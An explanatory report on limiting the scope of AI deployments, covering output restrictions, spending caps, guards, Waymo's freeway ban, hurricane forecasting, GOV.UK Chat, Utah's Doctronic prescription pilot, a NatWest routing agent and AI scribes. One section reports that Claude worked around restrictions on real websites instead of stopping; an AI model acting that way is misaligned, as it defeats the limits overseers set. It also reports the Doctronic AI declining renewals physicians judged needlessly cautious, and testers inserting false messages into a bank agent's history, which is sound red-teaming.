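The surrounding software can also restrict what a model writes. A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Before choosing one, the software can rule out all those that would break a required format. If *A* is the set of permitted tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, the new probability of each permitted token is

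$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in A} p(s)},$$

and every other token gets zero.

Suppose the letter sorter may answer only "repairs", "rent", "applications" or "clerk", each of which is one token. For a certain letter, the model gives "repairs" a probability of 30%, "rent" 10%, and the other two labels 5% each. The remaining 50% goes to other openings, such as "This tenant is appealing". With the restriction, "repairs" rises to 60%, "rent" to 20%, and the other two labels to 10% each.

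The sorter now always produces a valid label and can't add an urgency score or a remark about the tenant. But the restriction also hides a warning sign, that half the probability lay outside the four labels. Ramnauth and colleagues caution that such methods guarantee an output's form but not its correctness, and that a poorly suited format can make the output less faithful. If the vendor reveals the probabilities, the office could pass a letter to the clerk whenever the four labels together have less than, say, 80% of the probability. It would first have to test that threshold on real letters.

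### Limits on volume, money and irreversible steps

Suppose the office later lets an agent refund overpaid rent. Ordinary software limits each refund to $100 and the number of refunds to 20 a day, and an accountant reviews them every five working days. If *n* is the daily number, *c* the largest refund and *t* the number of days between reviews, the most the office can lose before someone looks is

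$$L_{\max} = n \times c \times t = 20 \times \$100 \times 5 = \$10{,}000.$$

The limits cap the office's losses even if every refund is wrong. A required success rate protects the office only if the model is as accurate in use as the tests suggested. The daily limit matters as much as the limit on each refund, because without it an agent could pay out a mistaken $9,000 in one day as ninety refunds of $100. However, the daily limit can also delay correct refunds on busy days. If a correction to the rent accounts entitles 60 tenants to refunds at once, 40 of them have to wait or go to a clerk.

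Limits on volume don't help when even one error is unacceptable, such as revealing a tenant's new address to a violent former partner. The software can wait for an officer's approval before taking steps that nobody can undo. But Bloomfield and Rushby point to a long-known problem with such supervision. People tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely. An officer who has to approve 200 steps a day will probably stop reading them.

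The office can keep approvals rare by making more steps reversible. If "delete" only moves a file to an archive for 90 days, the agent can use it without asking. Nobody can recall a letter once it has been delivered to a tenant, so outgoing letters wait in an outbox until an officer releases them.

| Limit | Error it removes | Error that can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The drafting tool can open only the current tenant's record | Quoting a neighbour's debts | Misreading the right record |
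| The sorter can produce only four labels | Urgency scores and remarks about tenants | Choosing the wrong label |
| The refund tool stops at $100 a refund and 20 refunds a day | A runaway series of payments | Up to $2,000 a day in wrong refunds |
| Letters wait until an officer releases them | Sending a letter that nobody approved | Releasing a bad letter unread |

### Guards and very small domains

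A *guard* is a separate component that checks what an AI system is about to do and takes over if the action would break a safety rule. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a set block of airspace. An AI flies the aircraft, and a conventional navigation system tracks its position. If it leaves that airspace, a conventional guidance system overrides the AI. Engineers can vouch for the airspace limit without knowing how well the AI flies, because they only have to examine the guard.

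This works because the guard has its own dependable source of information. A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard requires the locations of other road users, which usually only AI can work out from the sensor data. If the car's perception misses a pedestrian, a guard that relies on the same perception will miss the pedestrian too.

Perception can also fail in less obvious ways. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept switching her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used those classifications would have had the same problem.

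Bloomfield and Rushby see the same weakness in safeguards inside a large language model. These may well help, but they depend on the same reading of the input as the answer they are meant to check. If the model has mistaken an appeal for a complaint about repairs, it may misread it the same way when asked to check its work. The office's rule for refused households is a better guard because it doesn't rely on the letter's text.

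Simple guards tend to be crude. An emergency brake that can't tell a cardboard box from a boulder will stop hard for both. Nuclear plants deal with this by putting a limitation system between the control system, which runs the plant, and the shutdown system, which stops everything if conditions become unsafe. The limitation system steps in when conditions drift, to keep shutdowns rare. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest standard, since an occasional failure of the limitation system costs money but doesn't make the plant unsafe.

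Another remedy is to give each guard a very small domain, for which Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the term *micro-ODD*. They suggest that a car could rely on radar and emergency braking in dense traffic, while on an open highway it could use longer-range cameras and simply slow down. A detector identifies the current situation and switches to the matching guard. Each guard can then be simple and still cause fewer false alarms than one designed for every road. The design depends on the detector, whose task Bloomfield and Rushby think is easy enough that it might not need AI, but they haven't measured how well the design works.

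The housing office could do this more easily than a carmaker, because an officer can act as the detector. The officer picks the type of letter from a menu before the model drafts anything. For an appointment letter, the guard rejects any draft whose date differs from the office calendar. For a letter about arrears, it rejects any sum that doesn't appear in the tenant's account. Neither guard has to interpret the letter, and a programmer can check each guard in an afternoon.

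Sometimes a change to the service makes the difficult guard unnecessary. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a driverless shuttle on its own closed track doesn't need sophisticated AI to perceive traffic. The office could add a box to its online form where tenants can say they want to appeal a decision, and ordinary software could send those forms straight to a clerk. Some tenants will overlook the box, so the rule for refused households has to stay.

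When a guard stops the model, a simple fallback has to take over. For letters, this can be a few lines of code that put the letter in the clerk's queue, where it can usually wait without harm. A car on a freeway cannot stop and wait as safely.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It expected freeways to be a different domain. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that one of its engineering directors said at the launch that collisions are more severe on freeways, and warned that construction and police activity can also differ there.

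At least 13 times in April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction, six times in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). The company paused freeway rides in May and issued a recall in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo's cars were back on freeways in July.

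On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

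California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the November incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

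The order applied only in California, but Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It kept testing on freeways outside California with specialists behind the wheel, and it continued its service on city streets, at more than half a million trips a week.

#### What the safety figures cover

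Waymo's record on city streets is very good. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports the company's own analysis of 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a difference of 841, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Waymo estimated the human figure from police reports and corrected it for unreported crashes.

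An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, supports the general picture. It examined about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% for human drivers, so the two groups drove on somewhat different roads.

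The 82% figure is good evidence for letting the cars continue in cities. Neither analysis includes freeways, though, so the figure can't show whether California was too strict about them.

Waymo says its recent construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so an injury figure for freeways wouldn't have settled the matter either. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking breaches of a lesser rule, which they call *safety performance indicators*. For example, a company could record how often its cars come within a metre of a pedestrian. Driving into a closed work zone is a similar warning, and California acted on it before anyone was injured. The housing office could likewise count how often a guard rejects a draft, instead of waiting for tenants to complain.

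#### Whether a system can tell that it has left its domain

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to certify that their cars are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their stated operating domain. How well this restriction works depends on how the car detects the limits of that domain.

A map is enough to enforce a limit such as a road type or a city border. But a construction closure may appear overnight, and the car has to recognise it from signs, cones and lights, so the limit relies on the same AI perception whose errors it was meant to protect against. The American Bazaar reports that, according to the federal road safety agency, cars sometimes entered closures because they failed to detect the closure signs, and at other times because the software prioritised avoiding other hazards.

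The second cause shows that recognising a limit isn't enough if the system can weigh it against other goals. A separate guard could treat a closure as absolute, but that might be dangerous too, since a car may have to swerve into a closed lane to avoid a collision. Simple rules work well for actions that are never necessary, such as reading a neighbour's file, but less well for driving.

California's ban replaced a limit that relied on the cars to detect construction sites with a freeway restriction that can be checked against a map. The ban should be much easier to enforce, but it also rules out all the freeway trips that would never have come near a construction site. The DMV could ban the cars from freeways and still allow them on city streets because its rules let it reduce a car's domain by area, road type or weather without withdrawing the whole permit.

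People could also tell the cars which areas are off limits. Since July 2026, California's rules have given companies two minutes to direct their cars away from an area after an emergency official sends an electronic message. Road crews could announce closures in the same way. The cars would then depend on someone remembering to send the message, but that is simpler to check than whether the cars can recognise every arrangement of cones.

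Fixing each failure as it appears may not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why with an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses, but after a billion uses, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first and only 1% of those in the second. If every construction site confuses a car in its own way, fixing the thirteen known cases does little to prevent the next one. The public reports don't establish whether this is why Waymo's corrections failed, but the possibility is a reason to prefer a limit that doesn't require a complete list of faults.

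### Models that work around a restriction

Language models can also continue a task after reaching a limit. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

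The company therefore removed the access instead of relying on the model to follow the restriction. This protects outside websites, though it probably makes the evaluations less realistic. A housing office can take a more modest step and treat a blocked action as the end of the task. If the drafting tool can't open a record, the surrounding software should stop the run and notify an officer. If the software instead returns the error to the model and lets it try something else, the model may find another route to the same record.

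### Handing over to people

Stopping a system is useful only if someone can finish the work. Meta has been testing a handoff to people with Muse, a personal AI agent that phones American businesses to book appointments, check stock and collect quotes. Shivam describes the test in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, based on internal company posts that Reuters had seen. When Muse couldn't complete a call, it could pass it to a trained human contractor. Meta turned the feature on for half its employees.

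Some of the failures had little to do with the quality of the AI. One insurance company repeatedly hung up when it recognised that a machine was calling, a problem that a human caller would solve but a better model might not. According to one of the posts, a Meta vice-president reported that human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time and that the AI alone did less well. Shivam gives no figure for the AI, so the size of the benefit from using human callers is unknown.

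Handing over a call also created new risks. Employees worried that Muse would accidentally pass sensitive information to the contractors, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist reference during a call. Meta replied that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive, and that the test was meant to help it add privacy protections before a public release. The limits on data have to cover the person who takes over as well as the model. A contractor who calls to move an appointment needs a name and a time, but not the customer's other messages.

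A dropped call is easy to detect, but if the agent books the wrong day, both sides may hang up satisfied and nothing triggers a handover. Google's earlier calling system, Duplex, was designed to recognise when it couldn't complete a call and to signal an operator. When Google extended it to a new kind of task, experienced operators supervised the calls live until the quality was good enough. Live supervision catches some of the errors the system doesn't notice, but it needs an attentive person for every call.

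Even a narrow system can need a lot of human help. Google limited Duplex to a few kinds of task, yet in 2019 about a quarter of its calls started with a human voice, and 15% of the others needed a person to step in. The AI completed about 64% of all calls alone. Current systems may do much better, but the calculation is still useful for planning. If clerks had to take over 36% of a thousand letters, at two minutes each, they would need 12 hours. The same share of a thousand eligibility decisions, at 20 minutes each, would take 120 hours.

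The clerk who takes over should receive the original letter and the reason the software stopped. It is probably better to leave out the model's guess, since people often accept a model's wrong answers and reading the letter takes only two minutes. A letter about a dripping tap can wait in the queue over a long weekend, but an appeal may miss its deadline, so the software should alert a supervisor to any letter that nobody has opened within one working day.

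## Scoped deployments in five sectors

The housing office is an invented example. Real organisations have used AI within stated limits in hurricane forecasting, government information, health care and banking, and have published some results. Only the hurricane forecasts have a record that outsiders can check against events. The figures for the other three come largely from the operators' own assessments. The example from nuclear power, the fifth sector, is hypothetical.

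### Hurricane forecasting

People expect hurricane forecasts to be approximate. Forecasters predict where the storm's centre will be at set times over the next few days, and the error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions. They can measure this error within days, when they observe where the storm went.

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its operations in June 2025, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Conventional models use supercomputers to solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while Google DeepMind's model learned patterns from past weather. Google also uses this model for everyday forecasts. In an August 2026 *Nature* paper, DeepMind found that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives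 coastal towns an extra day to prepare.

That result comes from the developer, but others have found something similar. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) describes an analysis by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. He found that over the whole 2025 season, DeepMind's model forecast both the path and the strength of storms more accurately than every other computer model, though it did better on some storms than on others.

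A single storm is weaker evidence of a model's skill than a whole season. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that in October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. But if a center runs ten models on one storm, one of them will have the best forecast even if all ten are equally skilled. Wallace Hogsett, the center's science and operations officer, therefore judges models over a season. The center also tested the AI models with its partners before using them for operational decisions, according to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026).

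The model is used only for guidance. A specialist compares its output with that of other models and decides what to tell the public in the official forecast. Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations division, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next. Blending several models' projections helps. If one model puts the storm 60 miles too far west and another puts it 40 miles too far east, their average is only 10 miles off.

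Averaging can't remove an error that the models share. Brown points out that the AI models were trained on a baseline produced with physics-based models, so a fault in that baseline could affect both kinds of model. Forecasters also can't find such a fault by inspecting the AI's reasoning. Two hurricane experts told KJZZ that they don't know why the models get a forecast right or wrong. Forecasters have to rely on the models' track record instead, which grows faster than the records available to most other users of AI.

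An approximate forecast still has to support a yes-or-no decision. DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm. Suppose 80 of them bring the storm to a certain town, and that such scenarios have matched real frequencies in the past, so the chance of a strike is 8%. If evacuation costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of losses in a strike, it is worthwhile above a probability of

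$$\frac{\$1\text{ million}}{\$20\text{ million}} = 5\%.$$

The town should evacuate, even though the storm has a 92% chance of missing it. A port that would spend $4 million to prevent the same losses should stay open until the chance of a hit reaches 20%. How much error is tolerable therefore depends partly on who uses the forecast, and the town has to accept many false alarms.

Storms that strengthen suddenly are the hardest to predict. In September 2026 Hurricane Polo grew from a tropical storm to a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class, in 24 hours. *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity* (Kieu, 2026) traces the difficulty to the training data. Global weather records contain millions of examples but too little detail about a storm's structure, and direct measurements are sparse over the open ocean, where much of a hurricane's development occurs. Simulations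 can fill the gaps, but they have their own errors.

AI models do sometimes predict rapid strengthening. About three days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in 2025, DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusually high confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly, and it did. That is encouraging, but such storms are rare, so evidence about them builds up slowly. Late warnings also do the most harm in these storms, because people may not have time to leave.

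### Questions about government guidance

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services, from income tax to childcare support, in the government's phone app. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the assistant's official launch on 14 May. In the seven weeks before that, when it was available without publicity, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions.

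The assistant may use only guidance published on GOV.UK, and it doesn't give advice. In the comments under the launch announcement, one reader asked whether the photo on a citizenship form should show the applicant or the referees, which published guidance could answer. Another wanted help linking an electronic visa to an account, which requires someone to open the reader's file. People in the pilots also asked for an adviser who could see their personal information, but the assistant can't yet transfer them to one.

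The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how the system keeps its answers to GOV.UK content. A language model first classifies the request, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer, and picks a response strategy from a fixed set. For a question, a search finds relevant passages on GOV.UK, and the model writes an answer from them with links to the pages. One check blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything, and another examines the answer before the user sees it.

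Ordinary software enforces only part of this boundary. It determines which pages the search covers, so the search can't return a passage from a stranger's blog. But the model still has everything it learned in training, and is only instructed to leave that out of the answer. The model also has to recognise a request for advice. "Can I get childcare support if I work part-time?" could be a question about the rules or a request to apply them to a particular family.

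GOV.UK Chat had two public pilots before its launch, with more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the assistant answers 88% of questions within its scope. If both rates apply to the same questions, the assistant answers 792 of every 1,000 in-scope questions accurately and 88 inaccurately, and leaves 120 unanswered. Users who get no answer have to search the website or phone a department, as before.

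The 88 inaccurate answers are the concern, though many of them simply cover only part of the question. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content. The developers tolerate partial answers as long as the assistant acknowledges the gap, and they rely on links so that users can check the source.

Links, the developers' main safeguard, help users check a doubtful claim, such as a surprising deadline. They are weakest against omissions, because they don't help users notice a benefit that the answer leaves out. The developers report that incomplete answers are a common kind of inaccuracy.

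The service that built the assistant produced the figures, using subject experts and automated tools. The number of answers reviewed is reassuring, at 1,338 in the app pilot alone. The figures for user opinion are less reliable. In a follow-up survey, 73% of app users found the assistant useful, but the app study analysed only 45 survey responses. If the 73% comes from those, the true figure could plausibly be from about 60% to 86%.

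Users also made 508 attempts to trick the assistant into giving a harmful or inappropriate response, and all of them failed. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.6%. That bound assumes future attackers will use the same methods, but they have good reason to try others.

In the web pilot, when users worded a question ambiguously, the assistant sometimes gave no answer even though the guidance covered it. It now asks them to clarify. The developers avoid fixes for individual questions because the guidance covers so many topics that each fix would do little for the rest.

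They also face a trade-off between speed and checking. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, and users liked a version that displayed each answer as the model wrote it. But a check that examines finished answers can't stop a sentence that the user has already read, so the team would have to redesign some of its safeguards before adopting that version.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, an AI system made by Doctronic has processed prescription renewals in Utah. State law normally reserves renewal decisions for licensed professionals. Under a temporary agreement, Utah doesn't enforce some of its rules against Doctronic as long as the company stays within set limits.

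The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure for renewing prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label. The system compares this with a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

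The agreement allows human review to shrink in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
- For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
- After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The list of about 190 permitted drugs is a major safeguard against harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the list excludes controlled substances, injected drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the list in the agreement includes metformin, a diabetes drug, even though the memorandum describes kidney tests as relevant to renewing it.

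#### Why a refill is not a clerical task

The company presented renewals as routine, and many are. But in April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the program immediately. They argued that a refill may look like an "innocuous task", but that each one requires a professional to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. The American College of Physicians (ACP) adds that a doctor may notice that a patient is getting worse when handling a refill request.

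Utah declined to suspend the Doctronic pilot. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) stated that a physician still approved every renewal. This answers the concern about the pilot's opening phase but not the one about what follows it.

Refusing renewals can also do harm. Regulators cite an estimate that 125,000 American deaths each year are linked to not taking medicines as prescribed. Existing practice isn't always careful either. Some clinics approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may issue an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. A fair evaluation would compare the pilot with these imperfect alternatives. But the regulators also concede that a full medical history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

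#### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Physicians considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

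| Outcome per 1,000 requests | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, and the first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, and only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, and neither physician agrees | 22 |
| AI declines, and the physician agrees | 193 |
| AI declines, and the physician finds this too cautious | 87 |

These results are promising, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The 97% agreement figure is also generous, because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, which could raise the figure but never lower it. A second review of the other renewals would probably have led to some new objections.

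A more serious limitation is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The dispensing record lists which medicines a patient has collected, but not a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a recent pregnancy or a doctor's recent decision to stop the drug. If the patient doesn't mention one of these, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement. A high agreement rate is therefore good evidence that the AI judges well from the information it has, but weak evidence that it gathered everything relevant.

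The regulators considered requiring access to patients' medical records, but instead had Doctronic recommend it or offer a free video appointment, and record why patients decline. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and a strict requirement might have excluded the people whom easier renewals would help most.

The phases are also too small to rule out rare harm. If the system seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, there would be a 78% chance of no such case among the first 250 patients and a 29% chance of none among the first 1,250. Reviewers may recognise a dangerous renewal before it hurts anyone, so their review is more informative than a count of injuries, but again only if the danger is visible in the file. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports no serious incidents in the first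 three months, but this is limited reassurance.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz says the company can adjust the system to approve more of the cases that physicians thought it had declined needlessly. This would help some of those 87 patients in a thousand, but it could also add to the 22 renewals that neither physician supported. The published results wouldn't apply to the adjusted system. An unnecessary referral is less harmful than a wrongly approved renewal, as long as a physician can see the patient soon.

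#### Changes to the boundary

The drug list has already changed. In May the regulators proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. For blood thinners such as apixaban, they proposed that the system ask about signs of bleeding before every refill and refer any patient who reports them. They also wanted a blood test on file for chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure. The state has since dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

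The regulators also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages per claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A company protected by such terms could ignore most of a patient's loss when deciding how cautious to make its system. The regulators proposed that neither the malpractice clause nor the cap apply to renewals.

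By August the pilot was still in its opening phase, and the state had begun an independent review. So far the program has measured only an AI that makes recommendations to physicians, not yet one that renews prescriptions alone.

### A bank's questions to customers in distress

When money disappears from an account, the customer may not know which team to call. The British bank NatWest built an agent that asks the customer questions and labels the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or "inconclusive". The bank treats a payment as fraud if a thief used the card without permission, as a scam if a criminal persuaded the customer to make the payment, and as a dispute if a shop charged for goods that never arrived.

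The agent decides which team gets the case, but not whether the customer gets a refund. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank limits the agent to that job. Its prompt sets out its role, the order of its questions and a list of things it must not do. Separate filters reject requests for other bank products, questions about internal procedures and messages in languages other than English. Another AI component checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to leave the chat, and directs those customers to a better route, such as a specialist phone line.

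The bank should measure misrouted scam reports separately from other routing errors, because an hour with the wrong team may decide whether the bank can stop a payment that is still on its way. A misrouted dispute about a pair of shoes does little harm, since the wrong team can forward it.

The published results come from simulations and staff tests. The researchers built about 3,000 artificial customers from transcripts of real phone calls and had the agent question them. The agent was 20% to 30.6% more accurate than the bank's old phone menu, depending on the language model, and GPT-5 did best. When the bank's own experts tested the agent through a web interface, the gain was 16%. The two tests may have used different versions of the agent, but the gap is a reason to be careful with results from artificial customers, who may describe their problems more clearly than frightened people do.

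Atreya and colleagues report only gains in accuracy, not the accuracy of either system. If the old phone menu sent 60% of cases to the right team, a gain of 30.6% would mean about 78% if it is proportional, or 91% if it is in percentage points. The researchers call the gains relative, which suggests the lower figure. Without the actual accuracy, outsiders can't tell whether the agent meets a required success rate, even if it is much better than the menu.

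The results for transferring customers to a person are more useful. The agent's *recall*, the share it identified of the customers who needed a transfer, was above 90%. So was its *precision*, the share of its transfers that were necessary. Suppose 50 customers in a thousand need a person and both rates are exactly 90%. The agent transfers 45 of the 50, misses five, and transfers five others needlessly. A needless transfer takes a few minutes of somebody's time, while a missed one leaves a vulnerable customer answering a chatbot's questions, so the bank should probably accept many more needless transfers in order to miss fewer people who need one.

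It will also struggle to monitor distress automatically. The researchers had a language model grade the conversations and compared its yes-or-no ratings with those of experts. The two agreed in 79% to 92% of cases on questions such as factual accuracy and compliance, but in only about 60% on empathy and frustration. Two graders who each answered "yes" at random 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time. The automated grader may therefore be no use for measuring what matters most to customers in this situation. The researchers accept that emotionally delicate cases may need human checks.

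Testers also attacked the agent, for example by inserting false messages into the conversation history. The bank strengthened its filters and replayed the attacks, which then failed. This confirms that the repairs work against known attacks, but it is little evidence about new ones. The language filter also blocks legitimate requests, such as a customer reporting a theft in Polish, so the bank has to make sure that these customers can reach someone another way.

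### Narrow tasks and forgiving tasks

A task is narrow if it involves few kinds of request, answer and action. It is tolerant if it still serves its purpose when some of the answers are wrong. People easily confuse the two, because a task that can be described in one sentence sounds safe. GOV.UK Chat has a broad task, covering any subject on which the government publishes guidance, yet it can often give a partial answer without doing harm. Doctronic's system has a narrow task, making one kind of decision about a fixed list of drugs, but a single wrong approval could put someone in hospital.

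In another Utah pilot, which began in October 2026, an app from Nolla Health scans a patient's face, grades the acne and prescribes one of eight creams or gels. Writing a first prescription is in one respect a bigger step than renewing one, because no doctor has chosen the drug. But the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The state requires advance review for only the first 100 patients, compared with 250 for Doctronic. The smaller number is reasonable if it reflects the milder harm, though Nolla's list of drugs is also much shorter.

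A nuclear plant could face the same confusion. Suppose its engineers use a language model only to search maintenance records, and keep it separate from the system that shuts down the reactor. Ten irrelevant documents would waste a few minutes, but if the search misses the one report of a cracked valve, a repair crew may start work believing the valve is sound. The separation prevents the model from interfering with a shutdown, but it doesn't make every search error harmless. The plant could accept irrelevant results but still require a conventional search of the records before any safety-related work.

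Narrowing a task does make it easier to test, since there are fewer kinds of case to cover. Whether it also makes errors more acceptable depends on what the organisation removes. Suppose a renewal service handles 1,000 requests, and each correct decision saves ten minutes. For 950 requests, an error does harm equivalent to 60 minutes. For the other 50, which involve riskier drugs, it does harm equivalent to 6,000 minutes. If errors are equally likely on every request, the break-even formula gives these required success rates:

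| Requests the service accepts | Average harm per error | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 357 minutes | 97.3% |
| 525, without half of the ordinary requests | 626 minutes | 98.4% |
| 950, without the riskier drugs | 60 minutes | 85.7% |

Removing almost half the work narrows the service but raises the success rate it needs, because the dangerous cases become a larger share of what remains. Removing only the dangerous 5% lowers the required rate by more than eleven percentage points.

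The housing office could make the same mistake with its mail. A model that only spotted appeals would have a narrower job than the letter sorter, with two possible answers instead of four. But it would need the 99.92% success rate worked out earlier for appeals, while the sorter needs only 75% on ordinary letters.

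## The argument for scoping, premise by premise

The case for task scoping rests on five premises:

1. The organisation can judge in advance how much error a task tolerates.
2. The errors it tolerates stay small in total.
3. People who receive rough answers treat them as rough.
4. The task boundary stays where the organisation drew it.
5. The work left inside the boundary is worth having.

Some critics think scoping lets through more harm than it appears to. Others want wider deployment and think scoping gives up too much.

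### Judging tolerance in advance

How much error a task tolerates depends on how people use the output, and some of them may use it long after anyone approved the task. Suppose the housing office approves a model to summarise phone calls, so that an officer can recall a few days later what a tenant wanted. A rough summary is good enough for that. Two years later, a different officer uses the summary as evidence when deciding how urgently the family needs to move, and reads that the tenant "has no health problems". The tenant had actually said that nobody had any new ones.

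Social workers already use AI transcription tools. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that these tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but that poorly reviewed output could have serious consequences. BASW's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that errors in care records could affect later decisions about people.

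Medicine has better measurements. An *AI scribe* listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Once finished, the note becomes part of the patient's record, and other doctors use it when they prescribe. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts and found that 18% left out something they would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. In 5.3%, there was an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as an instruction to start taking aspirin that the doctor never gave.

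Physicians made no changes to 14.9% of the notes that had editing data. If serious errors were as common in those notes as in the rated drafts, about 60 of the 7,545 notes would have entered the record with one. The true number could be much lower, because two thirds of the rated drafts had no faults and the unchanged notes may have come mostly from drafts like those. It could also be higher, because physicians may have missed serious errors in the notes they did edit.

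The buyers of such systems can misjudge how much accuracy matters. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province's procurement agency approved 20 AI scribes for doctors to buy. The agency tested every vendor on the same two simulated consultations. Twelve of the approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine invented information, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the tests. Yet the accuracy of the notes counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, while the vendor's presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A vendor could score zero on accuracy and still qualify.

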